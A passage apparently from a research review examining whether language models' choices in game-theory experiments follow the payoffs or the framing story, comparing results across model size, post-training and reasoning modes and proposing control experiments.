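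The role descriptions may have stopped the Qwen models from acting on payoffs they could read, but only the players without role descriptions were told to act strategically, and that instruction could have made the difference. It is also unclear whether the models without role descriptions were following the payoffs. In the 41 scenarios with a green equilibrium, showing the payoffs lowered Qwen2.5-32B's equilibrium play without role descriptions from 96.1% to 16.6%, although a model that followed the payoffs would have stayed in equilibrium. The combination of numbers and the word "strategic" may have encouraged choices that sounded selfish, whether or not they gave higher payoffs. The models may also have misread the table, which contained 64 numbers.

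The score is also strict because all four players must choose the equilibrium action. If each did so independently 80% of the time, the group would reach equilibrium in 41% of runs. A rate near zero could therefore result from a single role that rarely chooses the equilibrium action, such as an activist who always campaigns.

Removing the story also removes the names of the actions, so the minister's "limit" and "accelerate" become A and B in the bare matrix. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) showed that names can matter a lot even without a story. Copies of four older open models played 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with actions called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When asked for an immediate answer, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, even though the prompt identified mutual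 defection as the equilibrium.

This total cooperation continued when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name, removed the statement about the equilibrium or rescaled the payoffs, but ended when they gave the actions neutral names. Even with neutral names, the models were not good strategists. Across 48 newly generated games, Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3-70B in none. The action names could therefore explain part of the change in GT-HarmBench, at least in similar models.

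### A control that would separate the explanations

The three versions in GT-HarmBench differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations is right. A better experiment would use the same 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to the prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a textbook exercise | Keep the story in words and add a line calling it a game theory exercise | Less cooperation than in the story |
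| Harm to outsiders | Keep the story and its ranking, but make clear that the choice affects nobody else | Less cooperation than in the story |
| The role | Keep the bare payoffs and say that the player is a defence minister | More cooperation than with payoffs alone |
| The names of the actions | Keep the bare payoffs and call the actions "limit" and "accelerate" | More cooperation than with payoffs alone |

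Several causes could act together, so the experiment should also combine these changes. It could test the effect of harm by adding a bystander's payoffs to the bare matrix. If models cooperate more when defection lowers the bystander's payoff, harm to outsiders can affect their choices even without a story.

GT-HarmBench also lacks a version that ranks outcomes in words and has no story, which would separate the effect of numbers from the effect of removing the story. Kundu and colleagues wrote such prompts, with statements like "player 1 prefers outcome A over B", to study how models respond when told that the other player reasons as they do. *TMGBench* (2024) covers a wider range of games, with five story versions of each of 144 two-player games.

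To separate how well a model reads the payoffs from how it acts on them, researchers should ask it in a fresh conversation which action pays the player more for each move the other player could make. They could then compare cooperation rates in the scenarios where the model answered correctly. Half of the runs should swap the letters, and the set should include games in which cooperation is dominant, so that a model like Llama 3.2 3B can't get a perfect score by repeating one answer.

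## Do models respond when only the payoffs change?

Most recent models change their choices when the gaps between payoffs change, usually in the direction the incentives favor. Several also change their choices when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, although this gives them no new reason to choose differently. So a model's reaction to payoffs does not show that it understands the game.

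### Raising the cost of cooperation

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no story. They described an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds, called the actions L and R, and asked for a single letter.

The researchers asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times per situation, rather than having it play the game through. The answers show the model's strategy, including how it would respond to outcomes that might never occur in actual play.

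Each player got 10 points if both cooperated and *x* points if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + *x* and the cooperator got 0. Defecting therefore gained a player exactly *x* points in that round, whatever the other did. Pal and colleagues tested every whole number from 0 to 10 for *x*, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for values from 1 to 9. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers when the gain from defecting was small (*x* = 1) and when it was large (*x* = 9).

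| Model | First round: cheap | First round: expensive | After mutual defection: cheap | After mutual defection: expensive | After exploiting the partner: cheap | After exploiting the partner: expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 10 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 96 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 48 | 64 | 22 |
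| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 38 | 98 | 66 |

Four of the five models became less cooperative, mostly by becoming less forgiving. Every model still cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. Two copies of GPT-4o playing each other would nearly always open with cooperation at either cost and then keep cooperating, so their cooperation rate would miss most of the change in GPT-4o's strategy. Only Gemini became much less likely to open with cooperation.

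The changes were not always smooth. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection dropped from 94% to 10% between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. Llama's cooperation after being exploited fell from 86% at *x* = 1 to 10% at *x* = 5, then rose to 94% at *x* = 10, where cooperating makes the least sense.

In a repeated game, continuing to cooperate isn't necessarily a mistake, even when defecting would earn many more points in the current round. Suppose the partner cooperates until the model first defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating earns 10 points every round, while defecting earns 10 + *x* once and *x* in every later round. For any *x* below 10, cooperating earns more in total if the game is long enough.

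Claude's strategy is harder to defend. It defected after being exploited but always cooperated again after mutual defection. An opponent that always defects would therefore exploit Claude every other round, earning 10 + *x* and *x* in turn, or 5 + *x* on average. In a long game, Claude's strategy gave such an opponent no advantage over mutual cooperation, which earns 10 points a round, as long as *x* was below 5. But Claude kept using it when *x* was higher and constant defection earned more. At *x* = 9, the opponent would average 14 points a round and Claude 4.5.

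### Payoffs, the chance of another round and stated goals

Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. This changes the value of future cooperation but not the payoffs of a single round. At a 50% chance of ending, the game lasts two rounds on average. Cooperating with the unforgiving partner described above then earns an average of 2 × 3 = 6 points. Defecting also earns an average of 6, with 5 points in the first round and an average of 1 in total after that. At any lower chance of ending, cooperating earns more.

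Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 98% to 20% as the chance of the game ending rose from 1% to 50%. GPT-5 became much less likely to cooperate after exploiting its partner, while Claude's behavior did not change.

Llama's choices changed when the prompt mentioned a chance of the game ending, but did not depend on the size of that chance. After exploiting its partner, Llama cooperated 98% of the time when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", and never when the prompt added that the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round. Raising the chance to 50% made no further difference.

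In a separate test, pairs of models played exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. The other four cooperated to the end.

The same experiment can be used to compare the effects of payoffs and wording. Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to the prompt, such as "Maximize your own number of points" or "Think about fair outcomes". These sentences set a goal rather than told a story. The next table gives the change in cooperation in percentage points, weighting the five situations equally. These averages describe the models' strategies, not the cooperation rates that actual play would produce.

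| Model | Cost of cooperating rises from 1 to 9 | Chance of ending rises from 1% to 50% | Goal changes from own points to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | +80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −31 | −26 | +94 |
| GPT-4o | −20 | −2 | +75 |
| GPT-5 | −19 | −21 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −28 | 0 | +40 |

Changing the goal had a larger effect than either numerical change in every model except GPT-5, where all three effects were about the same size. But this comparison depends on the sentences used to state the goal, just as comparisons between stories and payoffs depend on the stories used. Going from "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" to "Be a saint" shifted GPT-5's choices by 97 points. A model that follows instructions should respond to such sentences, since they set its goal.

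The reaction to "Maximize your own number of points" is more surprising, because the prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated in 100%, 82% and 100% of first rounds without the sentence, and in none with it. Defecting from the start isn't a good way to collect points in a long game, since two players who keep defecting earn 1 point a round each, when they could earn 3 by cooperating. The models seem to have treated the sentence as a request for selfish play.

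### Raising the benefit of cooperation

Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which the prompt also stated, as a percentage, how similarly the two players reason. The basic payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Including the similarity score gives a change in payoffs more room to have an effect, because newer models almost always defect in this game without it.

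One way to use the score, which appeared in many of the models' written reasoning, is to treat a similarity of *s* as the probability that the other player will copy one's own choice, and to assume that the other player defects otherwise. Cooperating then earns R with probability *s* and S the rest of the time. Defecting earns P either way. With S = 0, cooperating is better when:

> *s* × R > P, or *s* > P / R

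The threshold is 50% with the basic payoffs. Kundu and colleagues then raised what each player gains from the other's cooperation while keeping the cost of cooperating at 1 point. In one version, R rose to 5 and T to 6, which lowered the threshold to 20%. In another, R rose to 10 and T to 11, which lowered it to 10%.

Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B followed the prediction fairly closely. With the basic payoffs, they needed a similarity of 60% to 80% to cooperate fully, but with the larger benefits they cooperated nearly every time from 10% to 30% onward. Claude Haiku 4.5 also began cooperating at lower similarity, but its cooperation fell again when similarity was very high.

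GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity with every set of payoffs. Its reasoning treated the other player's choice as something it could not influence, which makes defection dominant however large the benefit of mutual cooperation, so the constant defection was not a failure to read the payoffs. Whether a model should respond to a payoff change can depend on its assumptions about the other player.

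In another version, Kundu and colleagues gave no numerical payoffs and described only which outcomes each player preferred. In their reasoning, the models still invented payoffs to fit the ranking, usually the familiar 3, 2, 1 and 0, and then calculated with those.

### Payoff responses before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how this second stage, called post-training, affects cooperation. They took seven families of open models with at most 8 billion parameters and compared three versions of each: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards.

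Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. The payoff results come from games in which the models could see up to the last 40 rounds. For each game, Liu and colleagues chose four values of one payoff setting, each making cooperation less attractive than the one before. They fitted a straight line to the four cooperation rates and measured how many percentage points it fell from the payoffs most favourable to cooperation to the least favourable. They call this the fitted drop. The table gives the average over the seven families.

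| Game | What changes | Base | Trained on examples | Trained on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Each player's return per unit contributed falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Shared resource | The private advantage of taking more rises | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Donation | The benefit to others falls while the donor's cost stays fixed | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | The cost of volunteering rises from 1/8 to 7/8 of the benefit | 9.8 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
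| Assurance | The bonus for a successful joint project falls from 40% to 5% | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |

Post-trained models responded more to payoff changes than base models in all five games. They were also less cooperative at every payoff value in the games shown in the table, so their cooperation started lower and declined more steeply. In the public goods game, for example, base models contributed about 57% to 60% of the time at any return, while the contribution rate of models trained on preferences or rewards fell from 42% to 31%.

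The responses are modest for such large changes in payoffs. Halving the return in the public goods game triples what a player loses on each unit contributed, from 0.2 to 0.6, yet the most responsive models still contributed in nearly a third of decisions. In the volunteer's dilemma, the models trained on examples responded about as much as the base models.

A fitted drop can mislead when cooperation is already rare. Models trained on preferences or rewards cooperated in only 12% of donation decisions at the most favourable payoffs, so their rate could fall by at most 12 points. Proportionally, their cooperation fell by about a quarter in both games. The straight line also hides reversals. In the assurance game, both post-trained versions cooperated more at the smallest bonus than at the second smallest.

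Partners' reactions could also have amplified the drops. All the players in a game changed together, and each could react to the others' defections over 200 rounds. The fitted drop therefore measures how a group of identical models responds to payoffs. A single model might respond more or less strongly to the same change if its partners' behavior were held fixed.

### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change the choices of a player driven purely by payoffs. Han and colleagues tested this by having two copies of a model play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player had to minimize its penalties, set at 0, 2, 6 and 10 before rescaling. They ran 200 games per model at each of ten multipliers, spread evenly over five languages and four combinations of cooperative and selfish instructions. The table shows cooperation rates as percentages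 at five of the multipliers, and the range in percentage points across all ten.

| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | Range over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
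| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

All five ranges are larger than chance would produce. Grok went from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, and in English its cooperation rate rose from 14% at the smallest multiplier to 100% at two of the larger ones. The models' rates also moved in different directions, so their average would have a range of only 15 points and would not reflect how any one model behaved.

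These changes show sensitivity to the size of the numbers, because the strategic structure is identical at every scale. Grok cooperated more when the penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10 than when they were 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, although both sets favour the same action.

Grok's cooperation rate did not rise or fall steadily as the stakes grew. It was 82% at a multiplier of 0.25, 63% at 0.5, 88% at 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. This pattern doesn't fit well with the explanation that the model responds to the stakes, for example by defecting when little depends on the outcome. Some feature of the printed numbers, such as decimals or the way the model splits digits into tokens, seems more likely to be the cause, but Han and colleagues did not vary the notation separately.

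At the two smallest multipliers, where no printed penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". At the other eight, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told "You are cooperative". For Claude, the difference between the two instructions shifted by 43 points across the multipliers. Its overall cooperation rate varied by only 8 points because the rates under the two instructions moved in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

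One possible reason is the story, which is set in a criminal interrogation. A "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the other suspect or one who helps the police. Han and colleagues think this ambiguity is the most likely reason why Qwen cooperated only 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish. If the size of the payoffs also affects which reading a model adopts, rescaling them changes the meaning of the story.

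Kundu and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They multiplied their payoffs by 3 and by 10 and found no qualitative change in how five models responded to similarity. The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In every model that Han and colleagues tested, raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 changed cooperation by less than 7 points. The largest effects came from fractional multipliers, which Kundu and colleagues never used. Kundu and colleagues also could not have detected a 7-point change, because they had ten answers per condition and standard errors of around 16 points where choices were mixed.

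The two studies also gave models different opportunities to calculate. Kundu and colleagues asked for written reasoning, and a model that works out the threshold P / R gets the same answer at any payoff scale because the multiplier cancels. Han and colleagues report about 80,000 tokens of output for 40,000 decisions by one model, or about two tokens per decision, which is enough for an answer but not for written reasoning.

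### Changing the game

Changing the ranking of the payoffs gives models the strongest reason to behave differently, and newer models do respond to it when the prompt has no story. In Kundu and colleagues' prompts without similarity scores, the models that defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly hunted the stag in the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, most chose to give way with 90% probability.

That 90% is the mixed equilibrium. If both players gave way, each got 0. If only one gave way, that player lost 1 point and the other gained 1. If neither did, they crashed and each lost 10. Against a player who goes straight one time in ten, both actions lose 0.1 points on average. A model could have remembered the answer from a similar example, but it is unlikely to have reached such a precise probability by picking the action with the largest possible payoff.

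This is a much clearer response than GPT-3.5's in Lorè and Heydari's experiment, and it agrees with Cobben and colleagues' results from bare matrices. These tests used the payoffs alone, so they don't show whether the same models would switch as readily inside a story.

### Incentives or the largest number?

The simplest shortcut, choosing whichever action could earn the largest payoff in the prompt, would also split Lorè and Heydari's four games into the same two groups as GPT-4 did. To rule out this shortcut, a test has to change which action is better while leaving the largest payoff where it was.

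Kundu and colleagues come close to doing this with their larger benefits. Raising R from 2 to 5 also raised T from 3 to 6, so the largest number was still a payoff for defecting. A model attracted to that number would have kept defecting, but three of the five models started cooperating at much lower similarity. They weren't simply reacting to larger numbers, because multiplying all the payoffs by 3 raised T to 9 without a comparable shift.

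A cleaner test does not need a similarity score. Suppose the prompt tells the model that the other player will toss a fair coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, and that it should earn as many points as it can on average. The payoffs are T = 10, R = 7 and P = 0, and S is either 1 or 5, so both versions are Snowdrift games.

Defecting earns (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 points on average in both versions. Cooperating earns (7 + 1) / 2 = 4 in the first and (7 + 5) / 2 = 6 in the second. Defecting is therefore better by one point in the first version, and cooperating is better by one point in the second. The third row multiplies the second version's payoffs by 10.

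| T, R, S, P | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting | Choice that earns more | Choice with the largest number | Choice that avoids the smallest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 1, 0 | 4 | 5 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| 10, 7, 5, 0 | 6 | 5 | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| 100, 70, 50, 0 | 60 | 50 | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

A model that follows the incentives defects in the first row and cooperates in the other two. A model that always picks the action with the largest number defects in all three. Cooperating in all three could mean that the model is avoiding the zero, or that it gives weight to the other player's points despite its instructions. A model that switches correctly between the first two rows and then changes its answer in the third can use the payoffs at one scale, but not when the same game is presented at another.

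## Do larger or reasoning models respond more to payoffs?

Larger models do not consistently respond more to payoffs than smaller models from the same family. Reasoning models often defect more, but a model can defect more without responding more to payoffs. Stories also still change reasoning models' choices. In the closest comparison, moral stories raised cooperation by 17 percentage points in a model without reasoning training and by 15 points in its reasoning counterpart.

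### What a high defection rate leaves open

"Responding to payoffs" can mean that a model can work out the best reply, that its choices differ between games, or that a change of story affects its choices less. One of these can be true of a model without the others. The percentages below are invented cooperation rates for three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Prisoner's Dilemma, business | Harmony, business | Prisoner's Dilemma, friends | Harmony, friends |
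|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the payoffs in every story | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows the payoffs except with friends | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three models defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma about business, so an experiment with only that condition would give them the same score, even though the payoffs never affect one model's choices and don't affect another's with friends. The full table still wouldn't show what each model can work out. A researcher would have to ask, and the model that cooperates with a friend might correctly answer that defecting earns more points.

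GPT-4's choices differed far more between games than GPT-3.5's in Lorè and Heydari's experiment, which suggests that larger models respond more to payoffs. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and the two models also differ in their training, which can change payoff sensitivity by itself. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that post-training made small models respond more to payoffs. The story also affected GPT-4's choices more than GPT-3.5's, so even this pair doesn't show that models that respond more to payoffs are less influenced by story.

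### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences other than size. Cobben and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of five families on their high-stakes stories. Subtracting a model's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma from its score in the Stag Hunt gives a rough measure of whether its choices depend on the game. A model that follows the payoffs and trusts its partner to hunt the stag would score 0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100% in the Stag Hunt, a gap of 100 points.

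The table gives the percentage of stories in which both players cooperated. It includes No Conflict, the benchmark's version of Harmony. The last two columns show differences calculated from the published scores. Cobben and colleagues do not report these differences.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | No Conflict | Stag Hunt minus Prisoner's Dilemma | No Conflict minus Prisoner's Dilemma |
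|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 85 | 100 | +58 | +73 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 38 | 96 | +25 | +83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 79 | 100 | +2 | +23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 84 | 100 | 0 | +16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 85 | 100 | +67 | +82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 31 | 100 | +22 | +91 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 64 | 100 | +15 | +51 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 39 | 100 | −27 | +34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 72 | 96 | −3 | +21 |
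| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 70 | 100 | −28 | +2 |

The larger model did not have a wider gap between the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma than the smaller model in any family. The two Llama models hardly distinguished between the games. In the other four families, the larger model's gap was 25 to 45 points lower.

The reasons differ between families. Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less than their smaller relatives in both games, and the drop was much bigger in the Stag Hunt. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Stag Hunt but far more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As a result, Opus cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always earns the player more points, than in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating can be the best reply.

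A player who distrusts its partner can reasonably hunt hare, so the low Stag Hunt scores of Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Pro could reflect caution rather than indifference to payoffs. No Conflict avoids this problem because cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The gap in cooperation between No Conflict and the Prisoner's Dilemma is about 10 points wider for the larger Qwen and Gemini models than for the smaller ones, but 7 to 19 points narrower for the larger Llama, GPT-5 and Claude models. However, there are only 28 No Conflict stories, and nearly every model cooperated in nearly all of them, so the gap depends almost entirely on how often a model defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

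Neither subtraction isolates the effect of the payoffs, because each game has its own stories. Many of the underlying risks appear in several games, so one could compare only the risks found in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but the characters and events would still change along with the payoffs.

The comparisons by model size are also imperfect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models in the table, so the table orders them by product line. Llama 3.2 and 3.3 are different releases. Qwen3 30B has more parameters than Qwen3 8B but does less computation per token, because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

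A model's scores on stories are a poor guide to how well it can use payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the payoffs, its gap was about +90 points, compared with −28 with the stories. The model could tell the games apart, but its choices in the stories depended mainly on something other than the payoffs.

### Reasoning models often defect more

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play one another in a Prisoner's Dilemma adapted from an experiment on people. The prompt described each model as an undergraduate taking part in a research project. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10.

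Some prompts described a game of exactly one round. Others gave the chance that the game would continue after each round, so a 0% chance also meant a one-round game. The table gives cooperation rates as percentages, with the reasoning model second in each pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in extended thinking, Anthropic's name for its reasoning mode.

| Model | Exactly one round | 0% chance of continuing | 50% chance | 75% chance |
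|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |

In the one-round game, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do well when a game has a clear solution. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated a quarter of the time, so reasoning does not always lead to defection.

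The games with a chance of continuing are a better test of whether o1 and R1 used the payoffs or simply defected. Against a partner that never forgives a defection, defecting earns more on average when the chance of another round is 50% (135 points, compared with 130 for cooperating), but cooperating earns more when the chance is 75% (260 points, compared with 205 for defecting). People in the original experiment cooperated more at 75% than at 50% (38% compared with 27%). None of the six models cooperated noticeably more at 75%, and o1 and R1 remained below 10% throughout.

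Constant defection could still have been sensible, because it is the best reply to a partner that always defects, and some partners almost always did. But the low cooperation rates of o1 and R1 don't show that either model was responding to the incentives.

There is better evidence that newer reasoning models respond more to payoffs. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became clearly less cooperative as the game grew more likely to end. Working out the value of future rounds takes several steps, so reasoning plausibly helped. The two models did not stand out from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in the same way when Pal and colleagues raised the immediate gain from defecting.

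### Finding the best reply to another player

The best reply can depend on the other player's likely move as well as on the payoffs. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Each model played three matches of 50 rounds against a program that followed a simple pattern. The program usually repeated its move after losing, and after winning it usually switched to the move that its last one beats. If the program has just won with rock, for example, it will probably play scissors next, so the best reply is rock.

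DeepSeek-R1 lost about 20 more rounds per match than it won, while DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1 each lost about 6 more than it won. After losing with scissors to the program's rock, many of the models tended to switch to paper just as the program switched to scissors, so they lost again.

R1 did better against a program with a different habit, winning 7 more rounds per match than it lost, but GPT-4o's margin was 12 rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model that outscored both programs. Evidently, a reasoning model that always picks the dominant action in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma may still fail to find the best reply when it has to infer the other player's strategy.

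### Lower contributions did not mean higher earnings

Reasoning models also contributed less in a public goods game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of each model play 15 rounds. In every round, each copy decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a shared pot, which then grew by a factor of 1.6. With all seven players in one group, a contributor gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed.

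Players also chose between two groups each round. In one group, members could spend a token to give another member a token or to take three away. The prompts described the rules without setting a goal.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
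| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

All five reasoning setups contributed less than the four models without reasoning training, but they did not earn more as a result. Each player would have received 40 tokens a round if nobody had contributed or punished, and 52 if everyone had cooperated fully. The copies of o1-mini earned slightly less than 40, and those of o3-mini at high effort earned 37.

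Punishment explains o3-mini's low earnings. At high reasoning effort, its contributions alone would have given each player about 47.5 tokens a round. Players earned 10 or 11 tokens less than that. Rewards only move tokens between players, while each punishment removes four tokens from the group's total, so the loss must have come from punishments.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used the same payoffs and setting throughout, so their experiment does not directly measure payoff sensitivity. Contributing little was not necessarily the best reply, since other members could punish a player who contributed nothing. The results show that these reasoning models were less cooperative in one game, and that their choices were not especially good for their own earnings.

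*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline in cooperation across several economic games. Groups that included the reasoning model o1 became less cooperative over repeated rounds and earned less together, even when only some members were reasoning models. It also found that reasoning reduced punishment of players who broke cooperative norms. The heavy punishment by o3-mini contrasts with this finding, so the effect of reasoning on punishment may depend on the model or the game.

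### Does reasoning weaken the effect of a story?

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 offer the best comparison because they have the same base model and size. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tested both in MoralSim, which gives models moral reasons to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions | Story effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | +17.1 points |
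| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | +14.6 points |

R1 cooperated less than V3 in both conditions, but the moral versions raised its cooperation by nearly as many percentage points. The 2.5-point difference between the two increases is too small to be strong evidence with only five runs of each setup. R1's proportional increase was larger, roughly twentyfold compared with fourfold for V3, but that ratio can easily overstate the story's effect because R1's rate started at 0.7%.

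R1 could clearly find the choice with the highest payoff. MoralSim's programmed opponents never changed their behaviour, so defecting or contributing nothing always gave the best result. On a scale from the worst available payoff (0%) to the best (100%), R1 scored 99.5% in the neutral version and 83.5% in the moral ones. The moral settings led it to give up points it had almost always taken without them.

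Reasoning appears to matter more in comparisons between developers. Averaging MoralSim's published results gives a story effect of 16 points for its three reasoning models and 29 for the other six, but these models differ in much more than reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, run without its reasoning mode, had a story effect of only 12 points, smaller than R1's.

A change of wording in Zheng and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma also had a smaller effect on reasoning models. Describing a single round as a game with a 0% chance of continuing raised cooperation by 62.5 percentage points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37.5 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other four models changed by less than 10 points. Each rate in these two conditions comes from 32 decisions, so a 9-point shift is a difference of three decisions and could easily be chance. R1 and o1 also cooperated so rarely to begin with that the new wording could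 hardly lower their rates.

None of these comparisons varies both story and payoffs in two models that differ only in size or only in reasoning. MoralSim could have made such a comparison for reasoning, because two of its models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, can run with reasoning on or off. It ran both only with reasoning off, to save money.

### Changing how much one model reasons

Some developers let users set how much a model reasons before it answers, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning within a single model. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort and 12.6 at high effort. If reasoning itself made models selfish, one would expect contributions to fall. But the high-effort results had a standard deviation of 8.6 tokens, much larger than the 3.3-token increase, so the trend is weak evidence.

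Kundu and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they tested Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort in their Prisoner's Dilemma with similarity scores. At high effort, Gemini switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating as similarity rose, as it should under the calculation with a 50% threshold. At low effort, cooperation rose gradually over several similarity levels.

The overall pattern was much the same at every level of reasoning effort, even when Kundu and colleagues turned reasoning off and asked only for a decision. More reasoning seems to have made Gemini's choices more consistent with the calculation without changing its general approach. They varied effort only for this model, with ten answers per condition, and kept the payoffs fixed, so the test doesn't show whether more reasoning would make Gemini respond more to a change in payoffs.

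More capable models may also have reasons to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability was associated with more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. This theory treats a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do, which can make cooperating with a near-copy the better choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A capable model that uses this reasoning would defect less often than one that simply chooses the dominant action.

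### Evidence from shopping decisions

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, compared models by size and reasoning in an experiment on consumer choice. They asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They kept the products the same but varied a sentence or two of added context. For example, the buyer had earned a small reward and felt like a treat in one version, and was making an ordinary, practical purchase in another.

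Every model chose the premium product more often when the context suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality. The average model was more than twice as likely to do so. Size had no consistent influence on this effect:

- In the Qwen 3 family, the two larger models (14B and 32B) reacted less to context than the two smaller ones (4B and 8B).
- In the Gemma 3 family, the 27B model reacted about three times as strongly as the 4B model.
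- GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two commercial models, reacted more strongly than Qwen 3 32B on average.

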